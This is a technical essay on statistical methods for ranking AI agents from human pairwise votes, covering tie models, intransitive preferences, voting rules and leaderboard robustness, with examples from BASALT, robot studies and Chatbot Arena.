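Weighting makes the ranking less precise. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 90 votes in the example give only as much precision as about 69 equally weighted ones. A careless vote on a rare pair also counts three times as much as one on A-B. Weighting can't help with pairs that the software never draws, and it requires a known probability for each draw. Organisers whose software always picks the most informative pair have no such probability, so they would need to draw some pairs at random. Anupam et al. and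 Atreya et al. drew their agents at random from the start, which is simpler when there are few agents.

### Hidden names and visible behaviour

The two robot studies, *CoArena* and the games arena all hide the agents' names from raters, which prevents people from favouring an agent because its developer is famous. A robotics researcher may still recognise a program from their own laboratory by its movements. Evaluators in Atreya and colleagues' scheme may also have a stake in the result, because they earn one comparison of their own agent for each comparison they run. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested how well the arena would withstand deliberate manipulation. The workers who watched the simulated robots were less likely to have such a stake, but they knew less about robots.

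The studies differ most in whether raters see how the agent worked or only what it made. Players in the games arena never see the agent coding. In *LH-Bench* (2026), raters likewise compare two finished interfaces side by side, with a link to the original design but no information about which agent built which. Judging only the result suits work that a customer simply receives, since a player, for example, has no reason to care how many times the agent rewrote a game's steering.

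For a robot or a web agent, the process can matter as much as the result. A robot arm might put a carrot on a plate but nearly knock over a glass on the way, and a web agent might return a correct list of bus fares but also accept a subscription. Raters can't penalise either mistake if they see only the result. When they do see the behaviour, they may also reward a confident manner that doesn't help the user, as preferences between equally successful robots suggest. Asking raters separately about the result and the conduct, as BASALT's forms did for harm to the village, would show which of the two decided their vote.

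Even when only the product matters, raters may need to use it rather than just look at it. Bai and colleagues also had an AI model judge short, silent recordings of key moments in each game. It rated Kimi K3 above GLM-5.3 for both visual presentation and playability, while the human players preferred GLM-5.3. The researchers attribute this difference to the players having experienced a whole session. If they are right, that is a reason not to replace play with video clips. However, the clips were also judged by an AI model instead of people, and the players' preference between those two agents might change with more votes.

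## What should be done with ties?

Ties are common when people compare agents. In the 2021 BASALT competition, raters called a tie in 80% of votes, according to Milani and colleagues. In 2022 the rate was lower and depended on the task.

| Task | Votes | Ties | Tie rate | Votes with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 201 | 27.8% | 521 |
| Waterfall | 682 | 210 | 30.8% | 472 |
| Animal pen | 914 | 404 | 44.2% | 510 |
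| House | 731 | 320 | 43.8% | 411 |

So many votes on the animal pen and house tasks were ties that the organisers collected extra votes on both. The animal pen task had 232 more votes than the waterfall task, but only 38 more with a winner. Across all four tasks, 1,914 of the 3,049 votes had a winner.

Milani and colleagues caution that the change of raters, from hired contractors to Mechanical Turk workers, may explain the drop from 80%, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agents had become easier to tell apart. The mix of agents also changed. The 2022 ranking included two human experts and the random agent, and raters probably found most comparisons with these three easy to decide.

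### What a tie can mean

BASALT's form had a single "draw" option. A rater might have chosen it because both agents did the task well, because both failed, because one did better by too little to notice, or because the rater wanted to finish quickly.

Organisers can discourage lazy ties by making a tie as much work as a choice. The 2022 form required a written justification for every answer, and Jangir and colleagues found that written explanations made their raters' judgments of robot videos more accurate. Their instructions allowed raters to say that two robots "performed equally well" if they performed similarly, so the same answer could mean that both had succeeded or that both had failed.

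In the games arena run by Bai and colleagues, players can vote for a tie or for "both bad". The arena stores the two kinds of vote separately, but the ranking counts each as half a win for both agents. A "both bad" vote doesn't help to order the two agents, but it records that neither game was good enough. A ranking can't show that, so organisers who collect such votes should publish each agent's share of them.

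Raters can also be made to choose without a tie option, which reveals slight preferences, like those that Atreya and colleagues' evaluators had between robot runs with equal progress marks. But raters with no preference can only guess. Their guesses will favour each agent about equally often, so on average the result is the same as giving each agent half a win, with extra noise.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

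The simplest option is to drop the ties and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes, as Jangir and colleagues did. The main alternative is to count each tie as half a win for both agents. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) write this as W + T/2, where W is the number of wins and T is the number of ties.

Suppose agent A is twice as strong as agent B, and raters choose A in 45% of votes, choose B in 23% and call a tie in 32%. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 2 to 1 for A, a gap of 120 Elo points. Counting each tie as half a win for each agent gives A 61% and B 39%, a gap of about 80 points.

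Counting ties as half-wins narrows the gap because it adds the same amount to both sides of the win ratio, which brings the ratio closer to one. The effect grows with the share of ties. If 79% of votes were ties and A still won two-thirds of the rest, the gap would be only 24 points.

Levtsov and Ustalov, who count ties as half-wins, produced this compression in an experiment with nine programs that detect abusive comments. The programs were not agents, and an automatic rule decided each comparison. When the researchers rounded the programs' outputs to yes or no, 88% of comparisons became ties. The fitted strengths of the best and worst programs were only about 55 Elo points apart, although the best was right 89.5% of the time and the worst 75.4%. The ranking by fitted strength still agreed closely with the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93.

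Counting a tie as half a win isn't wrong, but the resulting score predicts the share of points earned rather than the share of comparisons won. In chess, where a draw earns each player half a point, a gap of 80 Elo points means that the stronger player is expected to earn 61% of the points, not to win 61% of the games. A leaderboard that uses half-wins should explain this difference, because in the example raters prefer A in only 45% of votes.

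The difference matters most when some tasks are too hard for both agents. In the earlier example, one agent solves 60% of medium tasks and 7.0% of hard ones, while the other solves 40% and 3.2%. Suppose raters call a tie whenever both agents succeed or both fail.

| Tasks | Tie rate | Gap without ties | Gap with half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48% | 141 Elo points | 70 Elo points |
| Hard | 90% | 141 Elo points | 13 Elo points |

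If a tie counts as half a win for each agent, adding hard tasks that both agents fail shrinks the first agent's lead, although neither agent has changed. The lead then depends partly on how often the choice of agent makes a difference in that set of tasks, whereas a lead calculated without ties depends only on how often each agent wins when there is a difference.

Dropping ties loses less information than the number of discarded votes suggests, because ties contain little information about which agent is better. In the example with 32% ties, keeping them would add only about 4% to the information about the size of the gap, assuming the Davidson model described below. The larger problem is that dropping ties hides how close the agents are. With ties dropped, thirty votes that split 20-10 give a gap of 120 points, and so do thirty votes with 2 wins, 1 loss and 27 ties. If each tie is instead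 counted as half a win for each agent, the second gap is 12 points. Anyone who drops ties should therefore publish the tie rate for each pair.

Dropping ties can also leave agents without finite scores. If raters call a tie every time they compare two agents, that pair disappears from the data, and it may have been the only link between two groups of agents. An agent with 25 wins, 5 ties and no losses has an infinite score once the ties are dropped. Counting the ties as half-wins makes its score finite.

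### Models that include ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, since its probabilities for a win and a loss add up to one. According to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, counting a tie as half a win for each side is a common heuristic, but it is more natural to use a model that includes ties explicitly. Two standard models do this.

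Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that raters can't perceive small differences. A rater's impression of the difference between two agents varies around the difference in their scores. If the impression favours one agent by more than a threshold η, the rater chooses that agent, and otherwise the rater calls a tie. With θ = e^η, which is at least 1, this gives

P(i beats j) = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + θπ<sub>j</sub>)

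P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub> / [(π<sub>i</sub> + θπ<sub>j</sub>)(θπ<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)].

A threshold of zero makes θ equal to 1, which removes ties and leaves the Bradley-Terry model.

Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third option with a strength of its own. That strength is the geometric mean of the two agents' strengths, multiplied by a tie parameter ν:

P(i beats j) = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub> + ν√(π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>))

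P(tie) = ν√(π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>) / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub> + ν√(π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>)).

When ν is 0, this model also reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equal agents tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so they tie in a third of votes when ν is 1 and in 80% when ν is 8.

The example with 45% wins, 23% losses and 32% ties comes from Davidson's model with strengths of 2 and 1 and a ν of 1. The denominator is 2 + 1 + √2, or about 4.41, and dividing 2, 1 and √2 by it gives the three percentages. The win and loss probabilities have the same denominator, so their ratio is always the ratio of the strengths, and dropping ties therefore recovers the 120-point gap exactly.

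Rao and Kupper's model doesn't have this property. The table uses strengths of 2 and 1 in both models, so the agents' scores differ by 120 points in each row.

| Model | A wins | B wins | Ties | Gap without ties | Gap with half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 45% | 23% | 32% | 120 | 80 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 159 | 108 |

If raters behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, dropping ties exaggerates the gap between two agents, because the threshold for calling a tie removes a larger share of the weaker agent's wins than of the stronger agent's. Counting each tie as half a win for each agent then gives a more accurate estimate of the gap. Whether to drop ties therefore depends on how raters decide to call them.

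In both models, the tie parameter depends on the raters' habits as well as on what they are judging. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how experts judge paintings, interprets ν as the experts' tendency to find two paintings indistinguishable. *EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models judge one another's behaviour, estimates a separate tie tendency for each judge. The same could be done for human raters of agents if each has cast enough votes. BASALT's ten most active raters in 2022 probably cast enough for a rough estimate of each one's tie tendency, but the others would have to share a parameter.

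Some agents may also tie more often than others. Ameli and colleagues fitted both standard models to votes on language models from Chatbot Arena and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. A separate tie parameter for every pair would fix this but would require a great many votes. They instead give each language model a few parameters and add the contributions of the two models in a pair to get its tie parameter. This reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude. But Chatbot Arena had collected over two million votes in its first year, while BASALT had fewer than 1,000 per task, so a ranking of agents rarely has enough votes to estimate much more than one tie parameter.

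### TrueSkill's draw margin

TrueSkill handles ties in much the same way as Rao and Kupper's model, but with bell curves. A tie occurs when the two agents' performances differ by less than a draw margin, ε. Before the vote, agent i's chance of winning is

P(i beats j) = Φ((μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub> − ε)/c),

where c² is again 2β² plus the two agents' variances.

After a tie, the update has the same form as after a win, with i in the winner's place and j in the loser's, but the factors v and w change. With t = (μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>)/c and e = ε/c, they are

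v = [φ(e + t) − φ(e − t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

w = v² + [(e − t)φ(e − t) + (e + t)φ(e + t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)].

If agent i had the higher mean, v is negative, so agent i's mean falls and the other agent's rises. If the means were equal, v is zero and only the σ values change.

On the Xbox scale, a margin of 0.74 means two equally skilled agents tie 10% of the time. When two new agents tie, both means stay at 25 and both σ values fall from 8.33 to 6.46. A win would reduce them only to 7.17. The tie is more informative because it places the difference between the two performances within a narrow band, whereas a win shows only which performance was higher. If one agent had already won a vote against the other, the means would be 29.4 and 20.6. A tie would then bring them to 26.1 and 23.9.

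The margin has to match how often raters declare ties. For equal agents to tie in 80% of votes, as in BASALT's first year, it would need to be about 7.6. If the software keeps the Python package's default of 0.74, every tie counts as strong evidence that the agents are nearly equal. For agents with many votes, each tie then pulls the means together and shrinks σ almost twice as much as it should. Organisers can estimate the tie rate from an initial batch of votes and set the margin accordingly.

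### Are agents that tie close in ability?

All of these methods except dropping ties bring two agents' scores closer together after a tie. The best test of whether they should comes from research on ranking language models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Tang who tested the Bradley-Terry model) analysed three Chatbot Arena datasets in which 30% to 40% of votes were ties. They took the votes in order and predicted each result, including ties, from the current ratings before updating them.

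Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and between 0.5% and 1.1% for TrueSkill and two other systems. In the dataset where Elo improved most, its accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come merely from making fewer updates.

To find what made ties more likely, the researchers then had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 user questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. Ties became less likely only in the widest tenth of gaps, by 4% to 11%.

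This is good evidence that we can infer little from a single tie about whether two systems are equal. It is weaker evidence against Davidson's model, which also predicts that the tie rate depends only slightly on the gap in strength. With a ν of 1, the tie rate is 33% for equal agents, 32% when one is twice as strong, and 22% when one is ten times as strong. The prediction test also used ratings that change after every vote, so it doesn't show how much ties would harm a model fitted to all the votes at once.

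In Minecraft, by contrast, the cave task, which Shah and colleagues designed to be the easiest, had the fewest ties in 2022, and the house task, which they designed to be the hardest, had nearly the most. Many of the house ties were probably between two failures, whereas many of the ties on easy questions were probably between two good answers. In both cases, the ties may reflect how hard the task was more than how similar the agents were.

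### When the choice changes the order

With two agents, dropping ties and splitting them always put the same agent ahead, because a split tie adds equally to both scores. With three or more, the two methods can rank the agents differently if some pairs tie much more often than others. Suppose raters compare a cautious agent, a bold agent and a baseline, with 30 votes per pair.

| Pair | First agent wins | Second agent wins | Ties |
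|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious – baseline | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Bold – baseline | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Cautious – bold | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When ties are dropped, the cautious agent wins 83% of its votes against the baseline and the bold agent wins 71%, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts the cautious agent first by 27 Elo points. When each tie counts as half a win, the cautious agent scores 19 out of 30 against the baseline and the bold agent scores 21, so the bold agent leads by 16 Elo points.

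Davidson's model also puts the bold agent first, by about 25 points. Its best fit matches each agent's total of wins plus half its ties, the same total used when ties are counted as half-wins. If every pair has the same number of votes, the two methods therefore give the same order and differ only in spacing. With one tie parameter, counting ties as half-wins shrinks every gap by a factor of roughly 1 + ν/2 relative to Davidson's model, so the proportions between gaps hardly change. Rao and Kupper's model also puts the bold agent first in this example.

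Which ranking is better depends on why the cautious agent tied so often. If raters happened to see it mostly on tasks where every agent fails, the ties reflect the tasks, and dropping them is fairer. If every agent was compared on the same tasks, the ties show that it often did no better than the baseline, and the ranking should count them.

Levtsov and Ustalov tested how ties unrelated to ability affect a ranking. They compared five text-generating models using an automatic measure of quality and turned a growing share of the results into ties at random. Even with 50% ties, the half-win ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average quality. They say this depends on how close the models are and the number of comparisons. The result is reassuring about random ties, but it doesn't cover agents that tie for different reasons, like the two in the example.

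Organisers can also create ties by merging the votes of several raters. Suppose two raters watch each pair of videos, and each independently prefers agent A with probability two-thirds. They both choose A in four-ninths of cases and B in one-ninth. If the organisers record every disagreement as a tie and then drop the ties, the odds become 4 to 1 and A's lead doubles from 120 to 241 points. Organisers can avoid this by counting each rater's vote separately.

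The rule for merging raters' judgements can also change the ranking. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts' and crowd workers' rankings of six language models, with two raters from each group judging every item. The two groups' rankings were identical under four of five rules for settling disagreements within a group. The fifth, a hypothetical rule, chose the first answer over a tie and a tie over the second answer. Under that rule, four of the six models changed places between the two groups' rankings, and Kendall's tau fell to 0.47. Jha attributes this to the second answer winning far more often than the first in the data. A rule for agent videos should therefore treat the left and right positions alike.

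Davidson's model is a sensible default for a published ranking of agents, because it predicts both wins and ties and doesn't shrink the gaps between agents' scores. Organisers should also refit the ranking without ties. If two agents swap places, the tie rates of the pairs they appear in will usually show why, and a separate record of "both bad" votes will show whether tasks that neither agent could do caused the swap.

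## What if the preferences do not form a single order?

The methods so far all produce one list of agents from best to worst. But raters might prefer A to B by 20 votes to 10, B to C by 20 to 10, and C to A by 20 to 10. Whichever agent is ranked first, raters preferred another agent to it by two to one. Circular preferences like these are called *intransitive*. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, point out that most statistical models of comparisons, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's, assume a single underlying ranking. They add that this assumption fails in many real settings.

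### How circles arise

Three orders of the same three agents are enough to make a circle.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A is above B in two of the orders, B is above C in two, and C is above A in two.

The three orders could all belong to one rater. In the waterfall task, order 1 might rank the agents by location, order 2 by the waterfall itself and order 3 by the picture. A rater who picks whichever agent is better on most criteria will then cast votes that form a cycle, without making any mistakes. Jiang, Lim and colleagues note in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) that anyone who judges by several criteria can face this problem. May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), partly from experiments, that utility theory can't describe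 people's preferences in many economic situations because it requires preferences to be transitive.

A rater who ignores small differences can also have circular preferences. Suppose agents A, B and C take 8, 6 and 4 minutes to build a waterfall, and each slower agent's waterfall is slightly prettier. A rater who overlooks a two-minute delay but not a four-minute one will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky examined such inconsistent choices in *Intransitivity of preferences* (1969).

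The orders could instead belong to three perfectly consistent raters. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. If ten raters hold each order and all of them judge every pair, the result is the 20-10 circle above. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that majority votes in a large enough group of consistent people can produce any pattern of preferences.

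The orders could also come from three tasks. If A is best at caves, B at waterfalls and C at houses, pooling the votes from all three can produce a circle even though raters agree completely on each task.

Luck can make preferences circular even with one task and one criterion. Suppose a rater scores episodes out of ten, and each agent has three equally likely scores: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. All three average 5, but A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Each winner's lead is small, about 39 Elo points.

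The remedy depends on the cause, which splitting the votes by task and by rater can show. If a circle disappears within each task, it comes from differences between the tasks. If it disappears within each rater's votes, it comes from disagreement between raters. If individual raters vote in circles, separate questions about location, construction and the picture, like those on BASALT's form, may reveal the orders behind their votes.

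### Circles that appear by chance

Small samples can produce circles even when the agents have a clear order. Suppose A beats B in two-thirds of votes, B beats C in two-thirds and A beats C in four-fifths, as in the running example. The majorities form a circle 18% of the time with one vote per pair, about 8% of the time with five, and less than 0.1% of the time with 30.

When agents are equally good, more votes don't make a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) less likely. With three equal agents, an odd number of votes for each pair and no ties, the three majorities can come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are circles, so the chance of a circle is 25% however many votes raters cast. Eight of the teams in the 2022 BASALT competition had nearly the same average score. If eight agents were exactly equal on a task, we would expect 14 circles among their 56 groups of three.

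A better check than counting circles is to fit a Bradley-Terry model, simulate votes from it for the same pairs, and see whether the real votes contain more circles than the simulated ones.

It is unclear how common real circles are in human votes on agent episodes. Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on Chatbot Arena, but those votes were on text, and the model can fail without any circle. Researchers could run the simulation on the public *BEDD* votes, although five to seven votes per pair would reveal only strong circles.

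### Testing whether one score per agent is enough

In the 20-10 circle, every agent has 30 wins from 60 votes, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Every prediction is wrong, but the leaderboard would look like an ordinary three-way tie.

The *deviance* measures how far the votes are from the model's predictions:

deviance = 2 Σ observed × ln(observed / predicted).

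The sum covers both agents' wins in every pair. Here the model predicts 15 wins each, so each pair contributes 2 × (20 ln(20/15) + 10 ln(10/15)), or about 3.4, and the total is 10.2. The model fits the three pairs' win rates with two score differences, which leaves 1 degree of freedom. If the model were true, a deviance of at least 10.2 would occur about once in 700 samples (p ≈ 0.001).

That is strong evidence against one score per agent but weaker evidence for a circle, which exists only if none of the three majorities is due to chance. If two agents were equally preferred, a given one would still win at least 20 of 30 votes about 5% of the time. The test also assumes that votes are independent, so the p-value will be too small if the same recordings are used for more than one vote.

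The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when the preferences do form a single order. If A beats both B and C by 200 votes to 100, and B beats C by the same margin, the order is A, B, C. But the deviance is 10.7, because under the model odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply 4 to 1 for A over C, and the observed odds are only 2 to 1. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) studies models for such data, which assume an order but not the exact Bradley-Terry formula.

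The same count gives 120 degrees of freedom for the 17 agents in *BEDD*. The standard p-value is unreliable when each pair has only a few votes, so organisers should compare the deviance with values from simulated votes here too.

### Splitting the votes into an order and a circle

HodgeRank, a method from Jiang and colleagues, measures how much of the data fits a single order. It starts with a number for each pair of agents that shows how strongly raters prefer one to the other, such as the log-odds. It then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers. The differences left over from this fit are the circular part of the preferences.

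The preferences form a lopsided cycle if, for example, A beats B by 24 votes to 6, B beats C by 22 to 8, and C beats A by 20 to 10. When every pair has the same number of votes, as here, an agent's score is its total lead over the others in Elo points, divided by the number of agents. A scores 40, C −18 and B −22.

| Pair | Lead in the votes | Ordered part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 241 | 62 | 179 |
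| B over C | 176 | −3 | 179 |
| C over A | 120 | −59 | 179 |

The circular part accounts for 93% of the sum of the squared leads. HodgeRank still puts A first, but the 93% shows that this order explains very little of the voting. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of information a "certificate of reliability". In the running example, the circular part is zero.

With many agents, the method can also show where the preferences are inconsistent. Circles of three often involve agents of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues explain that the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be meaningless in that case, while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is still reliable. Larger circles that don't break down into circles of three are more serious, because they can affect the whole ranking. They can exist only where some pairs have no votes, so an organiser who finds one should collect votes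 on those pairs.

HodgeRank takes little compute and is a good addition to a leaderboard, but its circular part includes random noise. That part also isn't zero in the example where A, B and C had a clear order but didn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. A pair with 30 wins and no losses has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to adjust that record first. The method only measures how circular the preferences are, so it can't predict that C will beat A.

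### Giving each agent more than one number

A model can predict circles if each agent has extra numbers besides its score. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose a multidimensional version of Elo. In its simplest form, agent i has a score s<sub>i</sub> and a position (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) on a plane, and the log-odds that i beats j are

s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub> + x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>j</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>.

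The last two terms depend on the angle between the two positions. If A, B and C have equal scores and are equally spaced around a circle of radius 0.895, each has log-odds of 0.69 against the next, or odds of 2 to 1. The model then predicts the cycle of 20-10 results exactly.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested Elo and a multidimensional version of it on eight Go programs. Three of the programs formed a circle. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, while the multidimensional version predicted all three correctly. Circles can arise in Go because the programs play against each other, so one can exploit another's weaknesses. This source of circles is absent when Minecraft agents are compared from separate recordings.

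The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016, uses a similar idea. It gives each agent two points in space, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. An agent has an advantage if its blade is close to its rival's chest and its chest is far from its rival's blade. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where rock's blade is at scissors' chest, scissors' blade is at paper's chest, and paper's blade is at rock's chest.

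Both models need far more votes than Bradley-Terry. The multidimensional Elo has about 50 numbers to estimate for 17 agents, and with so few votes per pair it would mostly fit noise. For three agents it can match any set of win rates, so a good fit is not evidence that the model is right. It is also hard to choose the number of dimensions, and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) observes that very little is known about how to do this for blade-chest models.

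These models are useful for predicting which of two agents a rater will prefer. They don't solve the problem of ranking, because describing a cycle of preferences more accurately doesn't remove it. Sorting the agents by s<sub>i</sub> alone again reduces each agent to a single number, which can't represent a cycle.

### Ranking by voting rules

Elections face the same problem, and social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, offers many rules for dealing with it. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, propose using these rules to rank agents. An important idea is the *Condorcet winner*, an agent that beats every other agent in head-to-head majority. Several rules always put such an agent first, but they treat circles differently:

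- Copeland's rule ranks agents by how many rivals they beat.
- The Kemeny-Young rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes.
- A *maximal lottery* gives each agent a probability, chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average.

Here is what each method does with the lopsided circle.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A first, B and C level |
| HodgeRank | A, C, B |
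| Copeland | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny-Young | A, B, C |
| Maximal lottery | C 43%, A 33%, B 24% |

Kemeny-Young puts C last because its order contradicts 34 of the 90 votes, fewer than any other order. The maximal lottery gives C the highest probability because C beats A, which beats B by a wide margin. Neither answer is wrong, but when the votes contain a real circle, the ranking depends on the rule, so organisers should choose the rule before voting starts. In the even 20-10 circle, however, all five methods treat the agents as equal.

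Voting rules and Bradley-Terry can disagree even when the majority preferences do not form a circle. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the agents A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both rivals by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B by 5 to 0, which gives A seven wins to C's six, so Elo puts A first. There is a case for C because a majority prefers it to each alternative, and a case for A because no voter ranks it below second, while two rank C last.

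Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to put C first. It gives each agent a score, and a vote for a winner w over a loser l adds a penalty of

1/(1+e^((s<sub>w</sub> − s<sub>l</sub>)/τ)),

where τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is near 0 if the scores agree with the vote and can't exceed 1 if they don't. In Bradley-Terry, the penalty for an upset keeps growing with the gap in scores, so lopsided results have more influence. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the scores with the lowest total penalty always put a Condorcet winner first.

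Finding those scores is harder than fitting Bradley-Terry, because the optimiser can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. In tests on 12,680 sets of election and ranking data, the method found the Condorcet winner at least 92% of the time when there were up to 500 candidates, and 56% when there were more. It also predicted the results of games between human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, slightly better than Elo. On average it put 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for Elo.

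Voting rules ignore the size of a majority, don't predict win rates, or both. Copeland's rule treats a 3-2 majority like a 30-0 one, so a single vote can reverse a result when each pair has only five votes. Soft Condorcet scores determine an order but don't estimate win rates. With few votes per pair, these rules are more useful as a check on a Bradley-Terry ranking than as a replacement for it.

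### When near-copies join the leaderboard

If preferences don't fit one order, the ranking also depends on which agents are included. Suppose a team adds a second copy of C to the 20-10 circle, and votes between the two copies split 15-15. B now ranks above A, because B usually beats both copies and A usually loses to them.

| Agent | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 44% |
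| B | 50% | 56% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

A Bradley-Terry fit now puts B 58 Elo points ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about either agent. This matters because teams often enter several versions of one agent, each trained slightly differently.

Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when the preferences don't form a circle. In an example by Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. When copies of B are added to make ten in total, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

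*Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, removes this effect. It looks for a mix of agents that no other mix beats on average and measures every agent against it. In the even circle, the mix is one-third of each agent. If C has a copy, C and its copy share C's third, and all the agents still score the same. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries and also works with other kinds of payoff.

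The protection has drawbacks. The mix can change sharply after a tiny change in the results, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge, and it may leave out most of the data. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents with automatic scores on 54 Atari games, it used only four of the games and found a four-way tie for first place. When they added a random agent and a human, it found a different four-way tie, based on four games, only one of which it had used before. For human votes, it is simpler to limit each team to one entry, or to give a family of near-copies the combined weight of one agent.

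### The 2021 competition, task by task

The choice of ranking rule can change the winner even when the preferences do not form a circle. In the 2021 BASALT competition, KAIROS won on average score, but Shah and colleagues' published scores give a different winner if each of the four tasks counts as one voter.

| Pair | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obsidian – KAIROS | obsidian | KAIROS | obsidian | obsidian | 3-1 |
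| NotYourRL – KAIROS | NotYourRL | KAIROS | NotYourRL | NotYourRL | 3-1 |
| obsidian – NotYourRL | obsidian | obsidian | NotYourRL | obsidian | 3-1 |
| obsidian – mina | obsidian | obsidian | obsidian | mina | 3-1 |

Obsidian beats each of the other seven entries on all four tasks, so it is the Condorcet winner. Under Copeland's rule, with half a point for a 2-2 split, KAIROS comes fifth, behind obsidian, NotYourRL, mina and yamato.kataoka. The pairwise majorities contain no cycles.

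Some of these results are within noise. Obsidian leads NotYourRL by only 0.08 on the waterfall and 0.12 on the house, while the difference between two agents has a standard deviation of about 1.0 on most of the tasks, given a typical σ of 0.7 for each agent. If the errors are independent, there is about a 43% chance that obsidian is really better than KAIROS on at least three of the four tasks, and about a 12% chance that KAIROS is better on at least three. Otherwise, each is better on two.

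Ranking agents by the majority of tasks also counts tiny leads on the house task as full wins. Without that task, obsidian is still the Condorcet winner, but KAIROS rises from fifth to third. The organisers' formula limited the effect of such leads, but it let an outstanding result on one task outweigh ordinary results on three. Someone who needs an agent for all four tasks would probably prefer obsidian, while someone who only wants waterfalls would be better off with KAIROS, regardless of either ranking.

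Ranking by pairwise majority may also be easier to manipulate than ranking by average win rate. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to train on to put a language model first. The median was 12 tasks under pairwise majority and 22 under average win rate. The number is lower under pairwise majority because a developer can neglect almost half the tasks. This applies to agents too, although the tasks in the paper had automatic scores.

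### Groups that a single order hides

Raters can disagree even when their combined preferences form a clear order. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations of users who rank six language models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. Every pair therefore splits 60-40, and a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from a to f. In the second, users are divided among ten different orders, which produce the same 60-40 split for every pair and the same ranking.

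If people try only the three top-ranked models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the first see only the three models they like least. Both populations produce identical pooled votes, so no analysis of those votes can distinguish them.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose a test called *local stability*. The top k models pass unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all of them. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than one-third, so the ranking fails. Moving f into the top three would fix this.

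To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers simulated users from votes on 20 language models in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), with a different typical ranking for each type of question. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four or five places when users with the same type of question had similar tastes, and passed when their tastes varied widely. The new method passed every time. The evidence comes from text and simulated users, but the same thing could easily happen with agents. If most raters valued a fast robot arm and the rest a careful one, a leaderboard that follows the majority could fill its top places with fast arms.

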